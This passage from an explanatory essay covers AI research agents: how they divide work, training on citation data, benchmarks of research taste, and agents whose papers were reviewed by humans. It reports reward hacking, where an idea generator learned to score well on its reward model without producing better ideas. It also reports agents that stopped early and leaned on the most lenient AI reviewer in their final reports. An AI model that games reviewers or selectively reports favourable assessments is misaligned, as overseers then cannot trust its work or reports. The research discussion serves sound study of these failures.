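Now suppose that the first to succeed gets all the credit. If both approaches work, each is equally likely to succeed first, and everyone using the winning approach is equally likely to get the credit. With all ten on A, each has a 6% chance of the credit. Someone who moves to B alone has a 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 21% chance. More people will move until seven are on A and three on B, when each has a chance of about 7% and nobody gains by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the researchers have divided the work without anyone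 telling them to.

The *priority rule* gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Michael Strevens defended it in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that discovering something a second time adds little for society, so rewarding only the first discoverer directs effort to where it is useful. AI research agents would follow such a rule only if someone built it into their rewards. If a reviewer scores each paper separately, ten copies of an agent that submit the same good idea all receive a good score.

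Too much communication may also reduce variety. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two options and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. When everyone saw everyone's results, the community settled faster but was more likely to settle on the worse option, because a few unlucky early results could lead everyone to abandon the better one. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later reported, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), that the effect appears only in a limited range of cases, mainly when the problem is difficult.

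The two studies of automated researchers differ on how much variety helps. In Wen and colleagues' study, nine agents free to choose their own directions soon concentrated on a few, such as having a model train on its own labels. Agents that each started with a different direction explored more widely, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Chen and colleagues found no relation between the variety of methods and the score, and giving five agents different ideas supplied by human researchers didn't help. Their agents surveyed the literature first and compared several candidate methods before each attempt, which may have made the starting direction less important. In both studies the agents shared their findings throughout, so neither tests Zollman's claim about communication.

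A group of identical agents can therefore choose problems badly in two ways. They may crowd onto one approach, as Kitcher feared, or they may come to prefer problems that nobody else values. A checker prevents neither failure, because it can test only the work that somebody has chosen to do.

### Learning a field's judgement from its records

If the danger is a private taste, an obvious remedy is to train on the judgement of researchers in a field. Tong and colleagues use citations as a measure of that judgement and call their method *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they made 720,341 pairs. Each pair had two papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. A language model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and guessed which paper had more citations. Its reward was 1 for a correct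 guess and 0 otherwise.

Tong and colleagues trained models of several sizes, and the table shows results for the one that was most accurate after training. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
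| Citations of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. The gains remained when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic or papers on similar topics, so the model had learned more than which names and subjects are popular. Citations predict review scores, which suggests that a field's members share some standards. This does not show whether those standards are conventions, since people may cite a paper and rate it highly because it is good.

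Journal decisions are another record of a field's judgement. In a separate project, also from March 2026, researchers fine-tuned language models to predict which of four tiers of journal a research idea had reached, in eight social sciences. Accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. In management, the best single model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of a panel of expert gatekeepers. The journals' past decisions apparently contain regularities that the experts did not apply, or could not see in a short pitch. Some of these regularities may reflect quality and others fashion, and training a model to predict decisions does not require it to separate the two.

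Tong and colleagues also used their citation model as a reviewer to train a second model. The second model read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas, and the reviewer compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of the others that it beat. A panel of three leading language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

But when the reviewer was a language model that had never trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement over 50% did not require a human field's judgement. AI reviewers trained the idea generator and AI judges then assessed it, which is close to the loop identified as a risk in the fourth step of the argument. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the proposed studies, so the ideas' real impact is unknown.

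Training on a field's record resembles anchoring an agent to human play, which kept Diplodocus compatible with people in Diplomacy while DORA, trained from scratch, did much worse. In both cases, the agent learns from human data which of many possible standards the people around it use. But in Diplomacy, the rules determine who wins, and the anchor only discourages moves that people rarely make. With community feedback, the score is the community's predicted verdict, so if the field overvalues fashionable topics, nothing else in the training corrects for it.

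Tong and colleagues' method includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty like the one in piKL. But it penalises departures from a reference version of the language model, and that version may not behave as good researchers do.

The records also contain different information. A human Diplomacy game records what people did in each position, including the poor moves, while a citation count reflects only how a finished paper fared and omits the ideas its authors considered and dropped. Tong and colleagues note that some important papers attract few citations at first. Once AI systems write and cite a large share of papers, a model trained on recent citations will learn partly from other models' choices, whereas the games used for Diplodocus's anchor were a fixed set played by people.

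### How far researchers agree

A shared standard can serve as an anchor only if the field has one. *TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic by Baig, Joren and Benton, measures how far AI safety researchers agree about which research is worth doing. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field judged 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal from 1 to 5. Those four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair.

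| | All judgements | Judgements made with strong confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

The initial agreement of 53% is barely better than a coin toss. It rose to 68% only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after a discussion, based on 65 comparisons. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. The two researchers in each comparison had not talked to each other, so the 68% cannot come from a standard they worked out in conversation. It is like a cross-play score, and suggests that researchers share some judgement when they feel confident.

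The field may still have a common standard despite the low agreement. The same model wrote all the proposals and filtered out the weaker ones, so many pairs may have been about equally good. When Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a score gap of at least two points, agreement rose to 83% for proposals that answered the same question, although few pairs remained.

They also used the transcripts to classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. This last kind is closest to a clash between conventions, and resembles the normative disagreement between negotiators with different ideas of fairness.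 Most of the others are mistakes or questions that an experiment could answer.

The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs on which a researcher had a clear and confident preference. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best language model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

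These results are consistent with the citation model's high accuracy, because citations combine the choices of many people. Tong and colleagues also compared finished papers with very different citation counts, while Baig and colleagues asked individuals about work that nobody had done yet.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models have their own taste. Three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and two PhD researchers rated the same 2,000 research ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a separate *reward model* on each rater's scores to predict which ideas that rater would prefer. They then tested every reward model on every rater's preferences, much as researchers pair Hanabi agents from separate runs.

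| Source of the training ratings | Accuracy on other language models' preferences | Accuracy on other people's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | 76–91% | 46–67% |
| A PhD researcher | 60–72% | 75% |

A reward model trained on one language model's preferences could usually predict those of another, even one made by a different company, but was much worse at predicting a person's. The two people also had preferences more similar to each other's than to the models'. Some of this may come from differences in procedure, since the language models scored seven aspects of each idea and were given a literature review for some of them, while the people gave a single overall rating, and the reward models received correspondingly different inputs. Two people are also too few to represent researchers in general. Still, we would expect this pattern if AI reviewers already share standards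 that people don't, even before anyone has trained them on each other's reviews.

Gu and colleagues then trained an idea generator for each of the three language models. Each model favored ideas from the generator trained on its own preferences. In the most lopsided case, Google's Gemini chose an idea from the generator trained for OpenAI's model in only 1 of 30 comparisons. So raters that mostly agree about existing ideas can still push generators in different directions, because training amplifies their small differences.

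Training on predicted taste alone was also risky. Gu and colleagues trained one version without the penalties for faults such as repeating earlier work or claiming unsupported gaps in it. The language model whose taste the reward model imitated preferred the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. The generator had evidently learned to score well on the reward model without producing ideas that the language model preferred, much as BRBot learned to depend on flaws in a model of human Diplomacy players.

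### Persuading a field

A researcher who has chosen and solved a problem still has to convince others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and a separate budget for experiments.

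The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. This might be because the agents worked to unfamiliar standards or because the work was bad.

Most of the evidence suggests that the agents did bad work. Their first ideas were similar to the authors' own, so they had not started from a very different view of the problem. They discarded these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no working signal existed, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". That inference would be unsound under any research convention. The agents also left more than half of their $3,000 budgets unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline.

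AI reviewers reached similar conclusions. Each agent could ask another copy of the model to review its draft, and over fifteen rounds these reviews never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. If the papers had failed only because people and models have different standards, the AI reviewers should have rated them higher. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were poor, so the AI reviewers may reject good papers too.

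Some of the faults were breaches of convention. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review. One had no figures in its main text and cited 16 works, while the human authors' version had 15 figures and cited 52 works. Both reviewers complained that the writing was dense. A field could choose a different page limit, but clear writing and knowledge of earlier work are useful under almost any set of conventions.

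The procedure may also have favoured the reviewers' own methods, since they had already used them to answer the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but did not remove this source of bias.

The agents also had access to outside AI reviewing tools, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports, although other AI reviews were far more critical. This does resemble the danger in the argument, because a researcher free to choose its reviewers can end up satisfying the easiest one. But Kirgis and colleagues did not train the agents on any of these reviews, so the experiment can't show how such training would affect their standards.

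To test this directly, researchers could train agents on AI reviews of their papers, then have people and models from other developers assess the papers without knowing who wrote them. If scores from the reviewers used in training rose while everyone else's fell, the agents would have learned either a standard shared only with those reviewers or a way to fool them. Repeating the papers' experiments would help distinguish the two, because sound work should replicate even if its style is unfamiliar.

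### When the human convention is a poor one

Anchoring AI researchers to human judgement also means copying its faults. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. These figures are consistent if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they agree on half of those, because 12.5% of all papers are then accepted only by the first committee and another 12.5% only by the second.

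A model that imitates a single committee would copy much of this randomness. Training on the decisions of many committees should average out some of it, but would keep any bias they share.

Wen and colleagues describe one such bias, which is that researchers usually publish their successes and leave out the promising ideas that failed, so others waste time trying the same things. Automated researchers record every failure by default. Everyone might be better off if the whole field reported failures, but a person who does so alone spends time on work that colleagues may not read or reward.

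The formula for a result's value shows how a field can get stuck in this way. Suppose each researcher has 100 colleagues, and each colleague who uses the same standard adds 0.01 to the value of the researcher's result. By itself, a result is worth 0.5 under the old standard and 1 under the new one.

| | Value of a result |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old standard | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| One researcher switches alone | 1 + 0 = 1 |
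| Everyone uses the new standard | 1 + 1 = 2 |

No researcher gains by being the only one to switch to the new standard, although everyone would be better off if the whole field switched. The new standard becomes the better choice once more than 25 of a researcher's 100 colleagues have adopted it. It is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and the old standard persists only because the field started with it.

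In this example, agents that imitate the field's past papers learn the old standard. Self-play agents that start at random, with about half of them on each standard, do better with the new one from the beginning, so they settle on it and produce results worth 2 to each other. But if one of those agents joins the human field and keeps using the new standard, its results are worth only 1, less than the 1.5 it would get by conforming to the old one.

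Where a checker exists, judging ideas by their results would let agents abandon human habits. Wen and colleagues suggest that research taste may matter less in such cases than trying a variety of ideas, since a simple method can outperform an elegant one. They also expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and suggest training them to be understandable as well.

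Chen and colleagues built a modest version of this into their system. Before an agent could test a method, it had to write a short paper that explained the method and its motivation and cited at least five earlier works. A second model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. The agents could choose methods that no person had proposed, but had to describe them in a form people already knew how to read.
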